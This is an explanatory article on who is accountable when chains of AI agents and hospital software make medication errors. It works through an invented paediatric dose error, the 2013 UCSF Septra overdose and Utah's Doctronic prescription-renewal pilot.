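# Accountability for errors in chains of cooperating AI agents

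## How a chain of triage, ordering and dispensing agents works

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. They act by calling other software, such as a database, a calculator or a hospital's ordering system. An agent chain is a series of agents, each acting on what the previous one passed on. A handoff is the point at which one agent or person passes a task and its data to the next.

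Hospitals already divide medication work among people in this way. A nurse assesses the patient, a doctor prescribes, and a pharmacist checks the prescription and dispenses the medicine. If agents take over these roles, an error at the start can pass through every later step, and it may be unclear afterwards who approved the result and who is accountable for it.

### Three agents and two handoffs

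| Agent | Receives | Decides | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The patient's complaint, measurements such as temperature and weight, the health record | How urgent the case is and which findings matter for treatment | A summary of the patient |
| Ordering | The summary and a set of dosing rules | Which medicine to give, how much and how often | A medication order |
| Dispensing | The order, dose limits and stock data | Whether the order passes its checks | The medicine, to whoever gives it to the patient |

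Each agent in this sequence receives less information about the patient than the one before. The triage agent has the record and the measurements, the ordering agent has a summary of them, and the dispensing agent may have little more than a name, a drug and a dose. The chain also covers only part of the medication process. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a pharmacy editorial, also includes preparation, administration, monitoring and later treatment changes in that process, and people still do most of that work.

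The most common layout is a pipeline, in which each agent passes its output to the next. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 45% of clinical multi-agent studies used a pipeline, 36% put a supervising agent in charge of the others, and 9% had several agents attempt the same task and combined their answers.

### Why developers divide the work

One agent could in principle do all three jobs. The case for splitting them is that language models tend to do worse on each task as unrelated material builds up in their input. Klang, Omar and colleagues measured this effect at Mount Sinai in New York in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (*npj Health Systems*, 2026). They gave four language models mixed batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 tasks, which involved finding research abstracts, extracting particular fields from a discharge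 note, or calculating a dose. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and could call every tool. In the other, an orchestrator, a controller that allocates work, sent each task to a separate worker agent with a single tool and then merged the replies. Answers were scored automatically and had to match the one correct string.

The orchestrated agents got 90.6% right with five tasks and 65.3% with eighty, while the single agent fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, stayed at or above 91.4% under an orchestrator but fell from 96% to 33.9% on its own. At the heaviest load, it also used 65 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) alone as it did under an orchestrator.

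These numbers favour dividing the work, but they are a much weaker reason to trust the answers, since the orchestrated agents still got about a third of the tasks wrong at a load of eighty. The models were small or old by the standards of March 2026 (Llama-2-70B dates from 2023), so a stronger single agent might stay accurate under heavier loads. A bigger limitation for a medication chain is that no worker in the experiment passed its work to another. Each did its own task and returned the answer, so a mistake affected only one item. Klang and colleagues therefore did not test what happens to an error when one agent hands its work to the next.

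*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports an experiment on 2,400 real cases of abdominal disease that split diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and naming the likely disease. Systems with a specialised model for each step generally beat a single model doing everything. But the system that combined the best component for each step reached the right diagnosis in only 67.7% of cases, against 77.4% for a top multi-agent system, although its information accuracy was 85.5%. Plausibly, a component's score in isolation is a poor guide to how well its output suits the next component.

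Dividing work among agents does not always save computation, either. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that agent systems brought modest gains but used more than ten times the tokens and took more than twice as long. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a medical benchmark in which collaborating agents did not consistently outperform advanced single models. These findings probably do not conflict with Mount Sinai's result, because its single agent had to handle up to eighty unrelated tasks at once. A system that handles one case at a time has no such load to divide.

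### An invented wrong dose

The following case is invented. Its doses serve the arithmetic and are no guide to treatment.

A child weighs 18 kg, which is 40 pounds. The triage agent has the child's age and weight in pounds, but it passes on "weight 40" without the unit or the age. The ordering agent applies a rule of 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram of body weight, takes 40 to mean kilograms, and orders 15 × 40 = 600 mg. The same rule with the true weight gives 15 × 18 = 270 mg. The dispensing agent compares 600 mg with the only limit it has, an adult single-dose maximum of 1,000 mg, and releases the medicine. No person looks at any of these steps, and the child is due to get 2.2 times the intended dose.

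At the first handoff, only the triage agent had all the information needed to prevent the error. Its developers could also have prevented it by using a message format that rejects a weight without a unit. The ordering agent received only a number. The number looked plausible, since 40 kg is an ordinary weight for a twelve-year-old, but the unit and age were clearly missing, and the ordering agent could have asked the triage agent for them.

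*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators cut the rate of wrong clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for agents that used GPT models. Such a calculator would not have changed the outcome in the invented case, because it would have correctly multiplied the same two numbers, 15 and 40.

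At the second handoff, the dispensing agent had a dose and an adult limit of 1,000 mg to check it against. At 15 mg per kilogram, an order exceeds that limit only if the recorded weight is above 66.7 kg, so the check misses pounds recorded as kilograms for every child who weighs less than about 30 kg. A limit per kilogram would also have missed the error if the agent had taken the weight from the order, because 600 mg divided by 40 kg is exactly 15 mg per kilogram. The agent needed a second source to check the weight, such as a fresh weighing or the date of birth in the health record, which a pharmacist with the record open would have had.

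The dispensing agent had a veto, meaning that it could stop an action but not start one. It had no reason to use the veto, given the data it received. If it had refused the order and the ordering agent had sent the same order again, the hospital would have needed a priority rule, which determines in advance whose instruction prevails when two conflict.

### Recommending, authorising and executing

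Authorising an action means giving the approval it requires, and executing it means carrying it out. A recommendation does neither, and the recipient is free to ignore it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes separating these steps as the typical way to keep someone accountable. In this arrangement, an agent may prepare a diagnosis or an order, but a licensed clinician approves it and becomes the decision-maker of record. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also distinguishes drafting orders for approval from placing them. It puts the human check before any action that is serious or hard to undo, when the check can still affect what happens.

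In the invented case, the ordering agent produced a dose that had no approval, and the dispensing agent treated it as authorised because it arrived through the channel used for authorised orders. The comparison with 1,000 mg then looked like another approval, though it showed only that the dose was below that figure.

The hospital might answer that it gave its approval in advance, when it switched the chain on. In that case the hospital is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Switching the chain on was a delegation, the transfer of a task and limited authority to an agent, which may delegate again. The strength of this answer depends on the limits the hospital set. If it authorised "paracetamol, up to 15 mg per kilogram of verified weight", the order for 600 mg exceeded the agent's authority, which anyone can show afterwards. If it set no limits, it approved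 whatever the chain would produce and can hardly disown the result.

### The problem of many hands

If the child has taken the 600 mg, asking who is responsible raises at least three questions. Causal responsibility is the degree to which an agent's act or omission brought about the outcome. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain the outcome and answer for it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and the law determines whether it falls on the clinician, the hospital or the developer.

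All three agents bear some causal responsibility, since each could have prevented the overdose by acting differently. Software can be a cause just as a worn brake can. Accountability goes beyond causation, and El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, count the duties to explain decisions, investigate incidents, notify the people affected and provide a remedy as part of it. An agent might draft the letter to the parents, but a person or an organisation has to take responsibility for it.

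The three agents were not the only contributors to the dose. One company may have built the triage agent and another the ordering agent. Hospital staff connected them, and someone in the pharmacy chose the adult limit, perhaps for a ward that had no children. Each can defend its own part, since the summary included the weight, the multiplication was right, the limit was real, and nobody was responsible for checking that the unit was preserved between agents. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, in which many contribute to an outcome and none of them seems answerable for the whole.

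Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, found versions of the problem throughout the 21 articles they reviewed. They sorted the concerns into seven:

- opacity that compounds as agents interact
- errors that spread and resist attribution
- clinicians who come to depend on the system
- weakening human oversight
- risks to privacy
- threats to patients' consent
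- the loss of a patient's individual circumstances as work passes through separate modules

The missing age and unit are examples of both the spreading error and the lost circumstances. But eight of the 21 articles were reviews, so the list is better evidence of what worries researchers than of how often these problems happen.

Xie and colleagues also describe failures that nobody can trace to a single component. Such failures may well occur, but the problem of many hands can arise without them. In the invented case, anyone who reads the messages will find the missing unit within a minute. Failure attribution means identifying, from the record of a failed task, the agent and the step that caused the failure. It is easier with a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who passed what to whom, with what authority and when. In Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single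 Agents in Health Care*, Omar, one of the researchers in the study, makes a related argument for orchestration, that the log shows which tool an agent called, what it returned and how the system assembled the answer. A hospital with such a log would know that the triage agent dropped the unit, but it would still have to decide whether the agent's developer, the staff who connected it or the doctor in charge of the ward is accountable for the error.

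Blame in these cases may fall on the nearest person rather than disappear. Xie and colleagues cite research on teams of people and AI systems in which the people tended to assume responsibility for failures, while successes were credited to the system. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, participants described a similar imbalance, in which the AI system acts but they remain responsible. El Arab and colleagues raise the concern that nurses could remain answerable for outputs that they lack the information or authority to control, but note that no study in their review has demonstrated this.

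### How much authority agents hold in practice

Reviews from 2026 suggest that a person nearly always makes the final decision. El Arab and colleagues examined 28 reports on nursing and related work, though these don't represent 28 distinct systems because several came from the same groups. Only four reports evaluated live or prospective workflows with patients. The AI systems in those four received outpatients, telephoned people before a procedure, supplied questions for a medical history or prepared a specialist consultation. In all four, a nurse or physician kept final authority over the clinical decisions.

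That authority varied between systems. In the telephone system, which Kini and colleagues evaluated over 1,606 calls, a registered nurse had to review and sign off every call, and the system's rules barred it from giving medication advice. In a trial of outpatient reception by Wan and colleagues, which analysed 2,164 patients, a nurse stepped in when the system detected uncertainty in its own response. The detector missed six of the 40 responses that a later review classed as uncertain or potentially harmful. Review triggered by detected uncertainty would be a poor defence against the overdose in the invented example, because an ordering agent that reads 40 as kilograms may not detect any uncertainty, and the nurse might never hear of the order. Reviewing every case has a different weakness. El Arab and colleagues point out that a signature proves that a checkpoint existed, but the reviewer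 also needs the information, the time and the practical ability to stop the process.

Surveys of health care as a whole report similar findings. Xu and colleagues covered 223 studies and found that systems consistently kept human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. They counted only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies, compared with 103 studies that relied mainly on standard test sets and 38 that used simulations. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, reviewed 43 agent systems and also found mostly simulated or laboratory tests. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), which draws on interviews with 20 people involved with such systems, describes agents that work under near-total human oversight.

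El Arab and colleagues found no chains that run from assessment to a released medicine with no person in between among their four patient-facing workflows, and the pattern that Xu and colleagues report suggests there are few, if any. Neither review establishes how many exist, because both cover publications and would miss a hospital that ran such a chain without publishing anything about it. Utah's pilots of AI systems that authorise prescriptions also suggest that these chains need not always include human approval.

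The reviewed evidence is thinnest on what happens after an error. El Arab and colleagues found no study that compared ways of assigning accountability, and none that evaluated how an organisation investigated an AI error or made amends for it. Evidence of how an organisation deals with a wrong dose that passed through several automated steps has to come from older hospital software.

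## A 38-fold overdose in a hospital with automated ordering and dispensing

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Benioff Children's Hospital swallowed about 38 tablets of the antibiotic Septra. His doctor had meant him to have one. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, told the story in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The order went from a doctor to a pharmacist, a packing robot and a nurse. Conventional hospital software carried it between them by following fixed rules, and people made the decisions to go ahead. No AI agent took part, but the error passed several checks in a row, as it could in an agent chain, and Wachter was able to ask people afterwards what they had been thinking.

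The boy had NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, and regularly took Septra. Wachter writes in *The Error*, a chapter of the book, that the hospital admitted him on 26 July for a routine colonoscopy. After taking the tablets he felt anxious, mildly confused and "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered. Accounts call the overdose 38-fold, 39-fold or 40-fold because they round the order for 38½ tablets differently.

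### How one tablet became 38½

The resident, a doctor still in specialist training, first entered the Septra order in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg). In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber gives the clearest account of what followed. The pharmacist asked for the dose to be changed to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet, and the resident typed 160. The ordering screen, part of a record system made by Epic, kept the unit the prescriber had last used. That unit was mg/kg, so the software recorded 160 mg for every kilogram of the boy's weight.

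The arithmetic is short:

- Intended dose: 1 tablet × 160 mg = 160 mg
- Dose given: 38.5 tablets × 160 mg = 6,160 mg
- Body weight that this implies: 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg/kg = 38.5 kg

The number of tablets equals the boy's weight in kilograms because the number the resident typed was also the strength of one tablet. Reading mg as mg/kg multiplies any dose by the patient's weight in kilograms. The same slip would give an 80 kg adult eighty times the intended dose, which ought to be easy to spot, but a 3 kg newborn would get only three times the intended dose, which might look ordinary.

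The Hospitalist attributes the overdose to one wrong number in a single field. In Salber's account, the number was right but the unit was wrong, which helps explain why people missed it. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the number they expected and overlooked how the software would use it. The overdose also arose from a correction, during which the software kept the last unit. This probably saved time for prescribers adjusting a weight-based dose, but it was dangerous for someone replacing a weight-based dose with a fixed one.

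### What each link checked

What each link took for granted is partly an inference from how it acted.

| Link | What it checked | What it took for granted | Could it stop the dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order screen | The dose, against preset criteria | That the doctor wanted the same unit as before | No, it warned the doctor but let her continue |
| Resident | That she had entered 160, as the pharmacist asked | That the pharmacist had worked out the dose and the unit was mg | Yes |
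| Pharmacist | The new order, before approving it | That the doctor had made the change he requested | Yes |
| Robot | Which medicine to pack, and how much | That the pharmacist had approved a safe dose | Probably not, since its job was to pick and pack |
| Nurse with a barcode scanner | That the tablets matched the order | That the doctor and pharmacist had checked the dose | Yes |

The pharmacist had the strongest power to stop an order. In *The Pharmacist*, another chapter on O'Reilly's site, Wachter describes a rule that no order could go from the doctor's electronic signature to the nurse without a pharmacist's approval. But in this case the pharmacist was reviewing a change he had requested himself, and he saw the number he expected, 160. A colleague who didn't know about the request might have read the whole line, including the unit.

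The pharmacy robot removed an accidental safeguard. Someone who had to count out 38½ tablets by hand would probably have wondered why one boy needed so many, but the robot packed them in sealed, barcoded packets and sent them on. UCSF had begun to phase in its robotic pharmacy in October 2010. It expected the robots to take over manual work so that pharmacists and nurses would have more time for decisions about treatment, which was a reasonable aim (UCSF, 2011).

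According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and thought the dose seemed like a lot. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She then scanned the first packet, and the scanner confirmed the full dose. She guessed that the boy might be in a research programme and gave him the tablets. Salber adds that the nurse was a float nurse, one who fills in on different wards, and was unfamiliar with this one.

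Seegert lists the nurse among those who ignored alerts, which fits poorly with GBH's account and with Seegert's own statement that the computer confirmed the dose. The nurse seems to have set aside her doubt because the scanner gave no warning.

### Alert fatigue

According to The Hospitalist, the software warned both the doctor and the pharmacist that the dose was too high, and both let it stand. Part of the explanation is alert fatigue, in which busy staff stop responding to warnings because they receive so many, most of them unimportant.

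In *The Doctor*, a third chapter on O'Reilly's site, Wachter describes how alerts constantly bothered the resident. Even an order to give a feverish child Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, every four hours set one off. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from the US government's patient-safety site, cites the Septra case and says that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". This advice was disastrous for this order but probably sound for most others. PSNet notes that most alerts of this kind have no clinical importance and that clinicians should ignore them. But someone who has learned to dismiss alerts quickly may not notice the rare one that matters. Seegert reports that the UCSF system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy.

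The resident's experience was common. PSNet describes research in which primary care clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs received more than 100 alerts a day. It also reports that clinicians override the vast majority of warnings from ordering systems, including those about potentially severe harm. PSNet's *Finding fault default alert* describes a similar failure, in which a default setting led to an overdose of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. The resident in that case overrode an alert, the hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode another, and a community pharmacy did not question the dose.

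PSNet recommends removing trivial alerts, grading the rest by severity and interrupting clinicians only for the severe ones, but the evidence for this is modest. A Veterans Affairs programme that followed these principles and trained its doctors reduced alerts slightly, and experts have not agreed on the best approach. PSNet also cites a 2016 commentary which found that developers were reluctant to remove alerts because they feared liability if a patient was harmed without a warning. A developer can therefore protect itself by adding an alert, but the alert interrupts clinicians, who may be blamed for dismissing it.

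A limit that no single person could override would have stopped the 6,160 mg dose. Hospitals have some reason to use such limits sparingly, since they also block unusual doses that are correct. The nurse's guess about a research programme was wrong, but it shows that staff do not always see a strange dose as a mistake.

### Checking against the order and checking the order

The barcode scan worked as designed. It compared the dose in the packets with the dose in the order, and at UCSF both were 6,160 mg. It didn't check whether the packets contained the dose the doctor intended, which was 160 mg, or whether that intended dose was sensible, and the boy's safety depended on both.

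A scan checks the packet and the patient against the order. It can therefore catch mistakes made after the order, such as the wrong drug in a packet or the right packet at the wrong bedside, but not a mistake in the order itself. Scanning the remaining packets would not have revealed the error, since each scan would have used the same order.

More accurate packing does not help either. UCSF's *Robotic pharmacy aims to free the pharmacist, improve medication safety* quotes the director of pharmaceutical services as saying that there were no medication errors in the 350,000 doses prepared while the hospital phased in the robots. If "error" there means a difference between the dose and the order, then the robot made no error with the 38½ tablets either, because it filled a bad order exactly as written.

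Manual checks have the same limitation. Nurses learn to check the "five rights": the right patient, medicine, dose, route and time. PSNet's *Double dosing rules* describes a case where the day nurse and the night nurse both followed all five, as hospital policy required, but an error still happened because two safety policies overlapped.

To check the order itself, someone has to compare it with information from another source, and UCSF had several. The pharmacist had named the dose he wanted, the boy took Septra regularly, and the software had enough information to flag the dose as excessive. In the invented wrong-dose example, by contrast, the dispensing agent's only limit was too high to catch the error. The boy might have objected to 38½ tablets of a familiar medicine, but Salber reports that his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

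### What the hospital did afterwards

Seegert reports that the hospital changed its record system and internal processes, but does not specify the changes. In the phenytoin case, the hospital fixed the system by changing the default from three doses a day to one. A similar fix for the Septra screen would leave the unit blank until the prescriber chooses one. That would remove the risk of overlooking a preset unit, but it would not change the habit of dismissing alerts.

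GBH, Seegert and Salber do not mention any staff being dismissed or otherwise penalised, though this does not prove that none were. *The downsides of automating health care*, a physician's commentary (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), praises the hospital for publicising the case, and praises the staff, the boy and his mother for letting Wachter tell their stories. In an interview for HealthExec's *The Digital Doctor puts Healthcare’s Digitization on the Page*, Wachter said that there were "no villains" in his book and that the Epic system had not served the hospital well in this instance.

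His approach follows a principle he describes in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), that most errors come from faulty systems rather than bad individuals. Seegert's report says he proposed a "stop the line" culture as the remedy, in which any member of staff may halt the work when in doubt, without fear of punishment. This addresses the nurse's position well, because she already had the power to stop the dose but needed to feel that she could use it when the head nurse was busy and the computer indicated that the dose was correct.

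As with the invented dose, knowing what each person and system in the chain did does not settle who is accountable. A list of the people who signed the order, approved it and gave the tablets leaves out whoever chose the screen's default and whoever let trivial alerts accumulate. In PSNet's *New insights safety and health IT*, Wachter mentions a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology, a figure he thinks is probably too low. If a doctor misses a vital alert after seeing 57 others that day, an investigator may classify the result as human error, but Wachter counts it as harm from technology.

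Wachter's classification is more useful for prevention, because a hospital can reduce the number of alerts more reliably than it can make tired people read them all. But it does not excuse everyone who dismisses an alert. The doctor and the pharmacist were each warned about this dose and had the authority to stop it, so a fair investigation would have to consider what each could reasonably have noticed as well as how the software was set up.

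### How far the case applies to AI agents

The closest parallel between the hospital and a chain of AI agents is that each link trusted the previous one. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because they have grown used to it being right more often than they are. The dispensing agent in the invented case made the same mistake without having formed that habit. Both cases also involved a unit error, although the invented chain dropped a unit and the UCSF screen supplied the wrong one.

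Alert fatigue also affects people who supervise agents, and agents could make it worse. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined a language model that reviewed patients' medicines in Britain's National Health Service. In one case, a woman took ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as one 2.5 mg tablet and one 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet provides her intended dose of 3.75 mg. The system wrongly flagged a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. It also recommended urgently starting insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, who must already have been receiving it, probably through a pump supplied by specialists whose prescriptions did not appear in the record. These examples come from a single reviewing system rather than a chain, and they do not establish how often such mistakes occur. But they show that an AI checker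 can produce plausible false alarms, and a clinician who sees enough of them may start to dismiss the true ones.

Other features of the case do not apply to AI agents. An agent would not be reluctant to disturb a head nurse, so it could easily question a strange order if its developers gave it a way to do so. A language model might also recognise that 38½ tablets is an odd dose, which a packing robot with no dose check cannot. However, the UCSF screen applied the same rule every time, so the hospital could reproduce the fault and test a repair. A language model may respond differently to the same order each time, so one successful test after a repair is weaker evidence that the fault is gone.

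The largest difference is that three people at UCSF could have stopped the dose, and one of them, the nurse, doubted it before she gave it, whereas the invented chain has no one who could intervene. Putting a clinician back into the chain would restore a veto, but the doctor and the pharmacist at UCSF both had one and approved the dose anyway. A clinician who sees only the order and confirmation that the dose matches it would be as poorly placed to catch the error as the nurse was.

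## Utah's pilots of AI systems that authorise prescriptions

Around the start of 2026, patients in Utah became able to ask an AI system to renew a prescription. Doctronic, which runs the system, offers a chatbot for health questions and sells video visits with doctors. Under an agreement with the state, its software may authorise certain renewals, which Utah law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The agreement requires a doctor to check every renewal at first, then removes that requirement in stages. Each stage divides authority differently among the software, a doctor and a pharmacist.

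### How the state sets its own rules aside

Utah's legislature created an office for AI policy in 2024 and let it negotiate regulatory mitigation agreements. These agreements waive a rule, or change how it applies, for one company and one product for a limited time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign, and the main aim is to learn whether the rule should change.

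For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. Their contract, public as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), grants this relief for 12 months:

- Doctronic's software may authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription.
- The division will not act against the company for doing so without a licence, provided that the company keeps to the agreement.
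- The division will not discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, and who deals directly with neither the patient nor another health professional.

Patients keep every legal remedy, and Doctronic must still obey federal law. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the FDA's signal protects Doctronic less than a waiver would because the agency could change its position.

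### One renewal from login to pharmacy

The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the medicine and it is on an approved list of about 190. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A renewal takes these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, acknowledges a notice that the service uses AI, and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
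2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the medicine and dose and matches the name to the verified identity.
3. The software looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. The software asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
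5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacy receives the renewal, marked as coming from an AI system.

A person's approval comes between the fifth and sixth steps, but only in phase one. The numbers below are those in the signed agreement.

| Phase | Patients | Who approves before the pharmacy receives the renewal | What a doctor reviews afterwards |
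|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | A doctor licensed in Utah | Cases where doctor and software disagreed |
| Two | Next 1,000 | The software | Every renewal |
| Three | All later patients | The software | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the requirements for moving to phase two. Medicines now advance in groups, each after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company says doctors review a 10% sample of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to review every case. A full review would catch a bad renewal among the first 1,000 patients, though late, while a 10% sample would probably miss it.

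Once the software sends renewals itself, the state still regards a doctor as having approved them. The office says doctors sign each refill "either directly or through the protocol" they set for the software. This is approval in advance, which the hospital in the invented wrong-dose case might also claim. The claim is stronger here because the agreement fixes the medicines, the length of supply and the situations in which the software must stop.

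The pilot's limits might not prevent the invented overdose. Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is the first medicine on Doctronic's list. Leaving aside whether a child could enrol, the software could not have written the new order for 600 mg. But if an earlier prescriber had already made that mistake, the label and Surescripts would both show 600 mg, and the software would be comparing the order with a copy of the same order, much as the barcode scanner at UCSF did. Questions about side effects might reveal the problem, but the agreement's eight-part assessment does not include body weight.

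Doctronic describes its software as a multi-agent system but does not explain in the agreement how the agents divide the work. It promises to log every decision point and keep the log available for review. Reviewers could use the log to tell whether an error arose when the software read the photograph, questioned the patient or applied a guideline.

### "Autonomous" renewals that doctors approved

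Press reports in January 2026 gave the impression that the software was already working alone. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article relaying a Politico report, described renewals "without physician involvement", but also said that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) still described renewals without a doctor.

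The state had encouraged this reading. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the press release of 6 January, called the system autonomous and the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. That was a fair description of what the agreement would eventually permit, but not of what was happening. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter of 21 April, stated that a doctor was reviewing and approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The office's memorandum of 6 May also placed the pilot in phase one.

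Results from the first five months describe the same arrangement, in which doctors reviewed the software's recommendations. It is unclear whether the office has since let any group of medicines move to phase two.

The pilot's future is also uncertain. Its 12 months ran out in late October 2026 unless the office extended them. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, though the office's FAQ mentions up to two. Renewal is not automatic. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme after earlier criticism, but this does not establish that it granted an extension.

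### What the evidence can support

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study, co-written by its two founders, that compared its software with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care video or telephone visits. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, which is the company's best-known figure, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Experts reviewed cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the software's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

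The two match rates mean that about 95 diagnoses differed but only four treatment plans did. This may be because several conditions call for the same treatment, or because the researchers counted plans as matching quite generously. The study is weak evidence about renewals because urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a long-term medicine is still right for someone whose kidney function, blood pressure or other medicines may have changed.

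About three months into the pilot, state officials wrote in the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where its software and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely and that hard stops prevented controlled substances from being dispensed. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

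TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the pilot's results after five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

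- Recommended for renewal: 720, of which doctors accepted about 655 and wanted more information about 65
- Passed to a doctor: 280, of which about 193 needed it and 87 did not

In phase one, a doctor can hold a renewal like these 65 until the laboratory result arrives. In phase two, the pharmacy may already have dispensed the medicine by the time the doctor asks for the result. If the rate stayed the same in phase three, a doctor reviewing a monthly sample of 5–10% would see only three to six of the 65. Most of the 65 might be harmless, since a doctor can want a test result without finding the prescription dangerous, but the percentages alone are not enough to determine how many are.

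Even the 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two doctors would disagree about the same renewals. The office now expects companies to publish that comparison, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. The doctors in Utah also judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered, so their agreement is good evidence that the software drew a reasonable conclusion from the patient's answers, but weaker evidence that it asked the right questions.

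A threshold of 250 is also small for detecting rare harm. If 250 renewals produced no serious injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). Doctors can detect common errors in a sample of that size, but they cannot establish that a medicine which rarely causes severe bleeding is safe to renew without a doctor.

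### What the software cannot see

Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received. A full health record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. A specialist might have told the patient to stop a medicine that still looks current in the dispensing data.

In the office's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, officials considered requiring patients to either give access to that record or attend a free video or telephone appointment before a renewal. They rejected this because it would exclude patients who have no regular doctor or decline the appointment. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The officials instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept an appointment, and note the reason when someone declines both.

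The case for this softer rule rests partly on a comparison with ordinary practice. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The officials acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face, and because past records matter most in long-term illness.

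The officials' other argument is less convincing. They said a full record would add little for the listed medicines because the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results to renew three drugs on the list: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel. It also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for a fourth, the diuretic chlorthalidone. For these medicines at least, the missing record contains information that the officials themselves considered necessary.

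The proposed safeguards are more specific than the general instruction to refer complex cases. Before renewing a blood thinner, for example, the software would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned operations, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a doctor. A doctor would also have to see the patient at about day 90. The officials wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, taken off the list, and the state later removed it along with butalbital, a headache medicine.

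### What the pharmacist can check

The pharmacist who receives one of these renewals sees that it came from an AI system and carries a doctor's name. If anything looks wrong, the pharmacist may refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor through a direct line that the company must provide. The service can also pass on the original prescriber's details on request. The agreement does not require Doctronic to send the patient's answers or the software's reasoning with the prescription.

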